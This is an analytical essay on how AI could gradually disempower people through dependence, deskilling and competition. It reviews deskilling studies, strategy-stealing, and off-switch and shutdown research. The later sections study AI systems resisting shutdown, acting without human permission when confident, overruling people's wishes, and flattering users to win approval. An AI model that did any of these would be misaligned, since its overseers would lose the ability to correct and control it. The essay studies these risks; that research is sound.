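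He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union traditionally protects workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. These differences make it less plausible that disempowerment would be both global and permanent.

This criticism improves the argument more than it refutes it. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that the public might stay quiet because an AI-run security service could stop unrest before it started. But that applies only near the end of the process, and people might resist much earlier, while a strike could still close a factory. However, the machine-breakers resisted while employers still needed them, and by Jedlička's own account their direct impact was often short-lived. Competition might also reduce the differences between countries. Kulveit and colleagues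 quote a study of rivalry between states, which concluded that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

Jedlička also concedes that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He doesn't say under what conditions resistance would win, so his account leaves the mechanism unresolved too.

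His criticism applies least to a comfortable society. He expects radical movements to grow where people lose jobs and independence without compensation, and he lists redistribution among the things that could prevent this. Very few residents of the well-fed town in the opening example would risk prison over a budget item. Public anger is therefore a better safeguard against poverty than against the loss of control that might come first.

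### Whether comfort without influence can last

If all six claims are true, the town is a stage on the way to something worse, because the last claim describes people whose needs nobody meets. Some who share this worry think the end could come quickly. In 2024, Critch put an additional 50 percent chance on humanity gradually ceding the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with the last deaths most likely between 2040 and 2050. This is one researcher's personal estimate, and the case for it depends on whether people can stay comfortable after they lose influence.

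Rising land prices could end people's comfort even if their incomes grew and nobody meant them harm. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's incomes only double, so they become a much smaller and less important part of it. The amount of land stays the same, and if bidding for it keeps up with the economy, land will cost ten times as much. A household that used to spend a fifth of its income on the land under its home would then have to spend its entire income on it.

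People who owned their land would escape this, and a government could guarantee housing instead of the money to pay for it. Both protections work only as long as someone enforces them. Relative disempowerment can therefore lead to deprivation even if people's incomes fall no further, but only where they have to compete with AI for scarce resources.

Competition between societies is another danger, since looking after people costs money that a rival could invest. The size of the danger depends on the share of output that care takes. If growth is proportional to investment, a society that could grow by 10 percent a year by investing everything would grow by 7 percent if it spent 30 percent of its output on its people. After a century, a rival that started at the same size and spent nothing on people would be about 16 times as large. If care took only 1 percent of output, the rival would be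 about 10 percent larger.

One reason comfort might last is that feeding, housing and healing a fixed number of people at a fixed standard takes a smaller share of a growing economy every year. If this care took 30 percent of the economy at first, it would take 1 percent once the economy had grown thirtyfold. The most dangerous time would be early on, when AI had already replaced most workers but caring for people was still expensive.

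However, rulers may not provide for people even when doing so costs little. Ross suggests that in some oil states the public gets generous services while the government uses its money to dampen dissent. People there seem to have comfort without influence, and some of these states have maintained this arrangement for a long time. But their rulers are partly buying peace from people who could otherwise riot or stop work. Once a population can do neither, its rulers don't need to buy peace from it, however little it costs.

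Comfort without influence is probably not stable if it rests only on markets and self-interested governments. It could last if whatever runs society cares about people for their own sake, as the town's systems do. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that being needed won't protect people forever, but they don't show that nothing else could. To show that the town can't last, they would have to establish that competition or error will eventually corrupt even systems that began with good aims, and they leave that open.

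The residents would still be taking a risk that people with influence don't take. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that the systems stopped caring for people and nobody could reverse it, the town would have about a 37 percent chance of getting through a century. If people could notice and reverse nine out of ten such failures, the chance would be about 90 percent. The true yearly risk might be far smaller than 1 percent, and aligned systems might repair one another without human help. But the residents could not find out how large the risk was or do anything to lower it.

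## How sensible delegation adds up to dependence

People could also come to depend on AI without competition or bad incentives. Imagine that the town in the opening example has no rivals, that nobody profits from its dependence, and that its council hands over only the decisions that AI makes better. It could still end up with a budget that it can't amend, in five steps:

1. For one kind of decision after another, AI comes to make fewer mistakes than people do.
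2. Each time, people sensibly hand the decision over, and they keep the right to take it back.
3. People who no longer make a decision get worse at it, and young people never learn to make it.
4. Taking the decision back therefore costs more each year.
5. Eventually it costs more than anyone will pay, so people still have the right but never use it.

The council could go through all five steps without doing anything that seemed unwise at the time.

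In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called this danger enfeeblement, meaning that people who rely on machines for long enough lose the skill and the will to run things themselves. Every generation so far has had to teach the next how to run civilisation, because nobody else could run it. Russell put the total effort at about a trillion person-years. Once machines can hold the knowledge and act on it, people lose the practical reason to keep teaching it. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside took up the idea in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), warning that people could gradually become dependent even if society provides for everyone who has lost a job. They describe companies racing to automate, but the five steps can happen without such a race.

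Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described something similar to an audience of bankers in July 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he feared that someone would misuse a very powerful AI, that an AI would refuse to be switched off, and that models would "kind of accidentally take over the world". In the third case, people rely on AI that is much smarter than they are and that they can't really understand, and society veers in a strange direction even though no one is malicious. Altman imagined a US president who can't do better than follow ChatGPT-7's recommendation but doesn't understand its reasoning, and he imagined handing OpenAI itself over to the model. Either choice "might be the right decision in any individual case", he said, but together such choices would move much of society's decision-making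 to a system that people don't fully understand.

Altman drew a comparison with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a person choosing among a computer's suggested moves could play better than either alone. Then computers improved until the person only made the play worse. Altman said this took two or three months, which is far too short, since Deep Blue won in 1997 and two amateurs using ordinary computers won a well-known tournament for such teams in 2005. But he was right about the order of events. Reviewing a machine's advice helps only while the reviewer can tell good advice from bad.

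Chess also shows that people can keep skills they no longer need. As Altman pointed out, the game has never been more popular. People kept playing because they enjoy it, but few of them would keep preparing municipal budgets for that reason.

### What it costs to take a decision back

Suppose the town's clinics decide 1,000 times a year whether to send a patient to hospital, and each wrong decision costs $10,000. An AI system that is right 97 percent of the time makes 30 mistakes a year, costing $300,000. Doctors who are right 90 percent of the time would make 100, costing $1 million. Returning the decisions to doctors would therefore cost the town an extra $700,000 a year, which a council that wanted doctors in charge might pay.

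After years without practice, the doctors might be right only 70 percent of the time. They would make 300 mistakes costing $3 million, so taking the decisions back would now cost $2.7 million a year, even though the AI hasn't improved and nobody has changed the rules.

The council could instead let the AI decide and allow doctors to overrule it when they disagree, but this also works badly. The table assumes that every decision is yes or no, and that the doctors and the AI make mistakes independently.

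| | Doctors in practice (90% right) | Doctors out of practice (70% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per year if doctors make every decision | $700,000 | $2.7 million |
| Cases where doctor and AI disagree | 124 | 312 |
| Disagreements in which the doctor is right | 27 | 21 |

Doctors who keep in practice are right in only 22 percent of their disagreements with the AI. Those who are out of practice object much more often and are right in 7 percent. A council that looked at these results would ask doctors to stop overruling the AI, unless they could tell which of their objections were right.

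The higher cost need not be permanent, because people can relearn. If the doctors went back to work and their accuracy rose in equal yearly steps from 70 to 90 percent, taking the decisions back would cost $8.5 million over the first five years, compared with $3.5 million if they had never lost their skill. The extra $5 million is a lot, but a town might pay it as long as somebody still knew enough to teach the doctors. Whether the cost ever exceeds what anyone will pay depends on how much people want control, which these figures don't measure.

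The doctors could also stay in practice by making 100 of the 1,000 decisions themselves. This would cost $70,000 a year and, if it kept them at 90 percent, would save the town $2 million in any year it took back all 1,000 decisions. Airlines do something similar when they send pilots back to the simulator. But the $70,000 represents seven extra wrong decisions every year, each affecting a patient, and the town benefits only if it takes the decisions back. A council could easily decide that the practice wasn't worth it.

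All of these figures are based on the assumption that each decision has a right answer, but many budget decisions have none. People might therefore hand over the questions that have answers and keep the choice of aims. This would protect them only if they could still judge which aims were attainable and what each would cost, and they learn to judge this partly by doing the work they would be handing over.

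### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when AI helps them comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the same doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others.

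The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 that the doctors did without AI in the three months after it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter might explain the fall in detection. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations almost doubled. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,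 found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had become so much less attentive that the AI couldn't make up for it, or perhaps that winter's patients had fewer adenomas.

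Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less focused and motivated when they work without it. If so, the cause is a change of habit, which doctors could probably reverse much faster than relearn a forgotten skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It counted the examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

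| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish result, 0.69, falls below that range, so the Norwegian trial seems to rule out a loss that large, though the two studies counted different things. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because three of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

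Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The AI also gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable help, so they had little reason to delegate anything to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

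### Beginners who learn with AI

The effect of AI on beginners may matter more than its effect on experienced doctors, because a profession can recover more easily from a lapse in attention than from its experts retiring when nobody has learned to replace them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 percent, about a quarter lower than the other group's 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people would need to check an AI's work.

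The lowest scores in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* came from developers who left the work to the AI, but the trial can't show that delegating caused them. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, developers were randomly assigned access to the AI but chose how to use it, so weaker programmers may have delegated more. The trial also covered only one library and one task, so the AI group might have caught up after a month on the job.

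Defenders of AI can answer that it is also a good teacher, and some trials support them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, people given access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when later tested without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains mostly went to people who had asked for explanations. Those who had asked the assistant to write text for them lost their gains when it was taken away. Liu and colleagues found the opposite overall effect in trials with 1,222 participants. AI improved people's work while they had it but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

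The price of help may also affect how much people learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles with no AI, expensive AI help or cheap AI help. Between the first and last rounds, which everyone played without AI, the rate of reward rose by 1.95 in the group with no AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order is consistent with cheap help discouraging practice, but the evidence is weak, since the difference between no AI and cheap AI passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10).

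AI can clearly teach people who want to learn, but the delegation argument is about people who only want the answer. A clerk who needs a letter by noon has a reason to ask AI to write it rather than explain how. Students have a reason to ask for explanations because they face exams. If AI always wrote better letters than people, though, schools might stop testing letter-writing, and students would have less reason to learn it.

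### People who ask AI how to live

At the conference, Altman also talked about young people who say they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything going on in their lives. He thought it would be bad and dangerous for people to live the way an AI told them to, even if its advice was far better than a human therapist's.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mainly counted conversations with the potential for this, such as those where Claude confirmed a delusion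 or a user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. Another Claude model rated each conversation from none to severe. In a test against human raters, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of theirs.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 of them. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

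Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were above average even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but below average when users had acted against their own values, often because those users expressed regret. A company that trained its AI to win approval could therefore unintentionally encourage reliance. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on prompts designed to invite such behaviour. The model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour much.

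The study looked at single conversations and couldn't follow anyone over time, so these rates don't measure how many people are losing the ability to decide for themselves. Its definition of disempowerment also leaves out one kind of dependence. A woman whose AI knows her values perfectly and makes every choice as she would have made it might be helpless without the AI. She still wouldn't count as disempowered, because her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can lose a skill without being disempowered, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

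### From doing the work to supervising it

*Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, October 2026) discussed the warning about gradual disempowerment alongside a workplace study, *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026). Armstrong and Shah studied more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, and interviewed the people who built AI tools and the managers and workers on the teams that used them. Where companies used generative AI, workers tended to move from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service workers, for example, now oversee a bot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. Machinists went through a similar change when computers began to control their mills.

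Armstrong and Shah found no consistent evidence that AI raised or lowered the skill that jobs required. Some tools let novices do work that used to take experience, while others required at least as much expertise as before. Companies and workers both had considerable choice about this. Supervising machines can also be demanding. Nuclear power operators are well paid, and people widely consider their work interesting, but workers who supervise factory machines often earn less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill.

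The study supports the claim that people stop doing tasks themselves once AI can do them. It doesn't show that their skills decay, because it didn't track what workers could do unaided, and most of the projects were only a few years old. EconoTimes describes an August 2026 position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long automation may erode the skills needed for supervision. The programmers who did worst at finding faults after using AI give some support to the second worry.

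### Whether the lost skills matter

People have lost many skills without regretting it. Altman told an audience of bankers a family story about maths teachers who thought the pocket calculator would be a disaster because children would never learn to use slide rules or logarithm tables. Schools taught more advanced maths instead, including calculus. When Altman was at school, teachers panicked about Google in much the same way.

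When calculators took over arithmetic, people could move on to harder work, but AI may take over the harder work too. People might still develop new skills, such as questioning an AI well or using one AI to challenge another, and these could be more useful for steering a society than the skills they lost. There is little evidence so far on whether people can become good at overseeing AI in this way without first learning to do the work themselves.

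Most lost skills don't affect control. People in a town where nobody can do long division can still decide what they want and change their minds. Their control is at risk if nobody can read a budget, notice that something has gone wrong, or run the waterworks during a dispute with the system that normally runs them. The delegation argument is convincing only for skills like these, and none of the studies measured them.

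An experiment with one task, lasting an hour or even a few years, is weak evidence about a civilisation, which has ways of keeping skills that an individual doesn't. Even if all nineteen Polish doctors got worse, a teaching hospital in another country could stay good and train their successors. Hobbyists, archives and a few specialists can preserve a craft for centuries. But short studies could also understate the danger, because the experienced doctors had learned their work before AI arrived. Nobody has yet spent a whole career in a profession where AI did nearly all the work from the start.

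### Whether dependence feeds on itself

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, makes the much stronger claim that dependence reinforces itself until nobody can reverse it. "Policy myopia" means governments focus on visible crises and neglect slow, hidden dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make this worse. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive compared with AI, so governments delegate more. Officials lose the ability to judge what the AI recommends, and the planners and analysts who could have rebuilt that ability leave or get reassigned to the latest emergency. Eventually, the AI systems keep applying old values that nobody can challenge. People still vote and governments still pass budgets, but the real decisions are made elsewhere.

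A loop like this can level off. Suppose losing one unit of skill leads people to delegate more and so lose another half unit, then a quarter, and so on. The total loss approaches but never exceeds two units. People lose all their skill only if each unit lost leads to the loss of at least one more. Sahoo gives plausible reasons for the links in the loop, but the conclusion depends on how strong those links are, and no study of doctors, programmers or companies has measured their strength.

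Sahoo also reports a simulation in which human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions, and reserving some attention for the most important problems, delays this to between 25 and 35 years but doesn't prevent it. Such figures depend heavily on the rates the modeller assumes. To use invented rates as an example, a government that lost 4 percent of its remaining capacity every year would be down to half in about 17 years, and one that lost 2 percent would take about 34. These times fall within Sahoo's two ranges. But if training also restored 3 percent of the original capacity each year, the government losing 4 percent would level off at three quarters of its original capacity.

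Sahoo argues that rational institutions won't pay for that kind of repair because it competes with more urgent needs. But governments pay for armies in peacetime and for fire brigades that spend much of their time waiting. The chain also starts with AI systems that pursue people's attention at the expense of their welfare, so it doesn't describe a society whose systems are aligned. The later part, in which people delegate, lose skill and find it harder to object, still applies to the town because it doesn't depend on attention-seeking.

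Visible failures could help people become less dependent on AI. If an AI system made a disastrous mistake in public, governments that react to crises might fund training for people again. Aligned and reliable systems would fail less often, so governments would have fewer such reasons to act. Voters keep paying for fire brigades because they sometimes see a fire, but the town's residents haven't seen a food delivery fail since the council's last amendment eleven years ago.

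## Whether aligned AI would prevent the loss of control

The residents of the town in the opening example had very capable help while they were losing control of their budget. They could have asked their AI systems to warn them before any step became hard to reverse, and aligned systems would have given the warning. The scenario therefore seems to contradict itself:

1. People want to stay in charge of their society.
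2. Aligned AI does what people want.
3. Therefore, aligned AI will keep people in charge.

If people lose control despite having supposedly aligned AI, there are two possibilities. Either the AI wasn't aligned, and this is a case of misalignment, or people didn't want control very much, and it is unclear what anyone would object to.

Even if aligned AI does what people want, and people want to stay in control, it might not prevent the loss of control, because "people" and "want" can mean different things in those two claims. Almost everyone may want humanity to stay in charge, while each AI serves a single company, official or customer. And someone who wants a say in how society develops over the next fifty years may also want a form filled in by noon without having to read it.

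### Whether people could keep their share of influence

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the objection more precisely. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use a similar one and gain about as much. The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy themselves, so the second player can't have one.

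Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people form 99 equal groups, each with aligned AI as capable as the unaligned system, each group should end up with about as much influence as that system, so people should keep their 99 percent. They don't need to know yet what they want to do with it, because their AI can gather money, knowledge and security for them to use later.

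Christiano lists exceptions. Aligned AI might be harder to build than unaligned AI. People are physically fragile, so some kinds of war would hurt them more than machines. AI might talk people out of their goals, and unaligned systems might take bigger risks or cooperate with one another more easily. People also care about things other than influence. If the AI spends its whole 1 percent on gaining influence and people spend only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI will account for about 9 percent of the spending on influence.

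Christiano treats this last loss as a one-time loss, but it would be far more serious if it happened every year. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and only one keeps people in charge. If doing so uses up a tenth of that group's resources once, and both groups then grow equally fast, it will hold 47 percent of the total. If doing so instead limits its growth to 8 percent a year while the other group grows by 10 percent, it will hold only about 14 percent after a century.

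Most of the exceptions involve unaligned AI, which the town doesn't have. But strategy-stealing shows at most that an AI can keep a share of influence in its owner's name. The owner controls that share only if she can still redirect the AI. In a discussion of the post, Christiano dealt with this by making control part of the request. The owner tells her AI to make her money and to make sure she stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than just to start a car company. Such an AI might well keep her in charge, but since she can't tell what counts as being in control, it would have to judge that for her.

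### Davidson's estimate

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) uses the objection against the argument that institutions serve people only while the institutions need them. Davidson accepts that AI could leave most people with little power, but he doubts that everyone would lose it. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

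He first argues that people could live on capital instead of wages, and that their AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the price of the computing power they run on, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax whatever AI earned. AI may produce most songs and essays, but people with money will choose which ones to pay for.

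Davidson then questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power. They would have truthful AI advisers, smarter than any human, to warn them of what was coming. They would be few enough to negotiate with one another and would have strong reasons to do so. Because the loss of control would be gradual, they could also see it begin and respond with AI's help.

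Davidson wrote these notes after a couple of days with the paper, and the figure is a judgment rather than a calculation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks people will lose control by default, even if every AI does what its user wants and the AIs never plot together, because people who give their AI more freedom will outcompete those who don't. The two mainly disagree about whether competition is stronger than people's ability to cooperate, and neither measures this.

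Jan Kulveit, first author of the paper Davidson was criticising, replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's AI is aligned with the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the AI has decided. If it is aligned with the president personally, the country is moving towards dictatorship. Kulveit compared the officials to British monarchs. The customs service has collected money in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say in the duties and could spend the revenue, but the present king has neither power.

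Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like takeover than gradual disempowerment. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but other people had to fight for most of the power that kings lost.

Davidson also asked Kulveit why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. The second question is a good reply to the fear that people will starve, but it doesn't address custodial dependence. An AI could protect everyone as the constitution requires even if no official could redirect it.

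Davidson tried to answer the question about officials himself. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and truthful systems make the company look bad. Governments might want AI that justifies their policies. Leaders could then come to believe their own systems' reassurances. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. His reasons were that AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere too, and that companies could keep a truthful version for themselves.

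### Obedience, welfare and self-determination

An obedient AI protects people's control only when they ask it to. Suppose a woman asks her AI to answer the council's letters, then to tell the council what she would have said at its meetings, and finally to stop sending her summaries. The AI does all three. It may point out that she is giving up influence, but it goes ahead if she insists. It would also help her regain that influence if she asked and still knew what to ask for.

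Someone who thinks the scenario is contradictory can argue that a truly aligned AI would notice when a person's wish for convenience conflicts with her wish to have a say. But an AI that put her wish to have a say first would be choosing between her wishes rather than obeying her. One reader of Davidson's notes pointed out that political leaders often appoint bad advisers or listen to them, and mentioned AI researcher Steve Byrnes's phrase "conservation of wisdom", the idea that an AI doesn't make unwise wishes wiser by satisfying them.

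An AI aligned with people's welfare could overrule their unwise wishes, but it might also conclude that they would be better off without a say, as the Machines do in Asimov's stories. Clark argues in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that a correct welfare goal rules out destroying people but doesn't by itself protect their power to overrule the AI.

The AI might count having a say as part of people's welfare, but this would protect their control only up to a point. In the earlier example, the clinic was worth 9 points of welfare and the park 4, so the steward would respect a vote for the park only if it counted the residents having their way as worth at least 5 points. The more harm a bad choice would do, the more reason the steward would have to override it, so the residents might keep control of minor decisions, such as those about park benches, but not of major ones, such as those about hospitals.

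A third possibility is an AI that values people's self-determination and won't trade it for comfort. Suppose the residents vote by 80 percent to 20 to give it permanent control of their budget. They lose that control if the AI accepts, but it overrules them if it refuses. It could offer to take the budget for one year at a time, but that would also be less than they voted for. It would have to decide which requests endanger self-determination, how much weight to give the other 20 percent and the children, and whether the voters understood what they were doing. An AI that makes these decisions has power over people, although much less than one that runs everything.

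Some courts have a similar power to strike down laws that voters support. People tolerate this partly because they can appoint new judges or amend the constitution. They could likewise write down in advance which requests an AI must refuse and keep a procedure for changing the list. They would stay in charge as long as they understood the list and could use the procedure. If they gradually lost these abilities, they could end up in custodial dependence even under an AI that tried to prevent it.

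### Why an AI might leave its off switch alone

An AI could instead be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down whether or not it agrees. This is difficult to design because an AI can't finish most tasks once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being shut down.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that AI systems that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so sets back their other goals.

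*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether an AI might leave its off switch alone because it wants to serve the person who controls the switch. In the game, a robot has a plan but isn't sure of the plan's value to the person. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or describe the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

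A rational person who knows what she wants will allow the plan if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the benefit of good plans and avoids the harm of bad ones. Its gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is the smaller of these two amounts:

- P(*U* > 0) × the average benefit of the plan when it is good
- P(*U* < 0) × the average harm of the plan when it is bad

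A robot that is certain the plan is good has nothing to gain from waiting, because the second amount is 0.

Suppose the town's AI plans to turn the library into a clinic. The change is worth 10 points if it suits the residents and −10 if it doesn't. The table shows the expected values of acting at once, asking a resident who is always right, and asking one who is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Acts at once | Asks someone who is always right | Asks someone who is right 90% of the time |
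|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 60 percent confidence, the AI gains 4 points by asking someone who is always right. At 99 percent it gains only 0.1, so even a small delay could outweigh the benefit. If the resident sometimes makes mistakes, the AI does better by acting alone whenever its confidence exceeds her accuracy. The doctors in the earlier example fell from 90 to 70 percent accuracy through lack of practice. An AI following this rule would then act without them above 70 percent confidence instead of above 90, so people who lose their skills also give the AI less reason to consult them.

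Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an obvious way to shut the car down would be reckless. A very capable AI might think it similarly reckless to let a town council overrule it on the budget.

Designers could make the AI less confident than its evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful, because it would ask about obviously good plans and drop some of them when people mistakenly rejected them. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even an uncertain AI may not defer, either because it doesn't value learning or because it isn't sure that it would learn people's actual preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that an AI has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

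An AI may have a reason not to wait for a person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational, when each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her AI assistant knows which version the deletion program suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

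| | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and waits for permission only with the modern one, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore serves her better by sometimes acting without permission, even though she always makes the best choice she can with what she knows.

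Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI which knows everything the person knows never needs to defer to them. The town's systems probably know almost that much, because they know how the budget works and can ask the residents what they like. Giving the person more information is a simple remedy, but in some cases it makes the AI defer less.

The AI in these games asks people only to find out which plan will turn out better, and the scoring gives no value to people making the decision themselves. An AI that valued their control would keep asking even after it knew the answer. Designers could also build in acceptance of shutdown separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a person's interests, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts correction. Such an AI might not disable its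 off switch, however confident it was that its plan was better.

Even so, perfectly corrigible systems could leave the town's council little better off. The systems would stop when the council ordered them to, but within a week people would have nothing to eat. To steer the systems as well as stop them, people would need to know what to ask for instead.

### Good advice that leaves everyone worse off

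Even if every person had an AI that followed instructions perfectly, they could all end up with something nobody wants. For example, two companies might each have a board that reviews every major decision its AI makes. The reviews are slow, but they keep the owners in control. The table gives invented scores for how satisfied each company's owners are, counting both profit and control. Company A's score comes first.

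| | B keeps human review | B drops human review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human review | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A drops human review | 10, 3 | 6, 6 |

A can raise its score by dropping human review whatever B does, from 8 to 10 if B keeps its own review and from 3 to 6 if B drops it. An honest adviser who takes B's choice as given will therefore tell A to drop review, and B's adviser will tell B the same. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies end up with 6, although both would have preferred the 8 they would have scored by keeping review.

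Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. Critch tells several versions of a story about a production web of automated companies. In one version managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. Banks either fall behind or automate themselves. Competition pushes people out in every version, so Critch argues that aligning one company's AI may not be enough to prevent this.

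An aligned company might never act against its owners, though. It could automate as fully as its rivals, earn as much, and spend the profit however its shareholders liked. Critch's argument depends on competition making the owners lose something that the profit can't replace. The scores of 6 in the table already include such a loss. If the owners didn't mind losing human review, both companies might score 9 without it, and the dilemma would disappear.

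### Whether honest negotiators would solve the problem

The two advisers could also talk and propose that both companies keep human review. This can work if the companies face the same choice repeatedly and each threatens to drop its review for good if the other does. A company that cheats gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, so the agreement holds if each company values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If each round is worth 90 percent as much as the one before, the agreement holds even when cheating goes unnoticed for six rounds.

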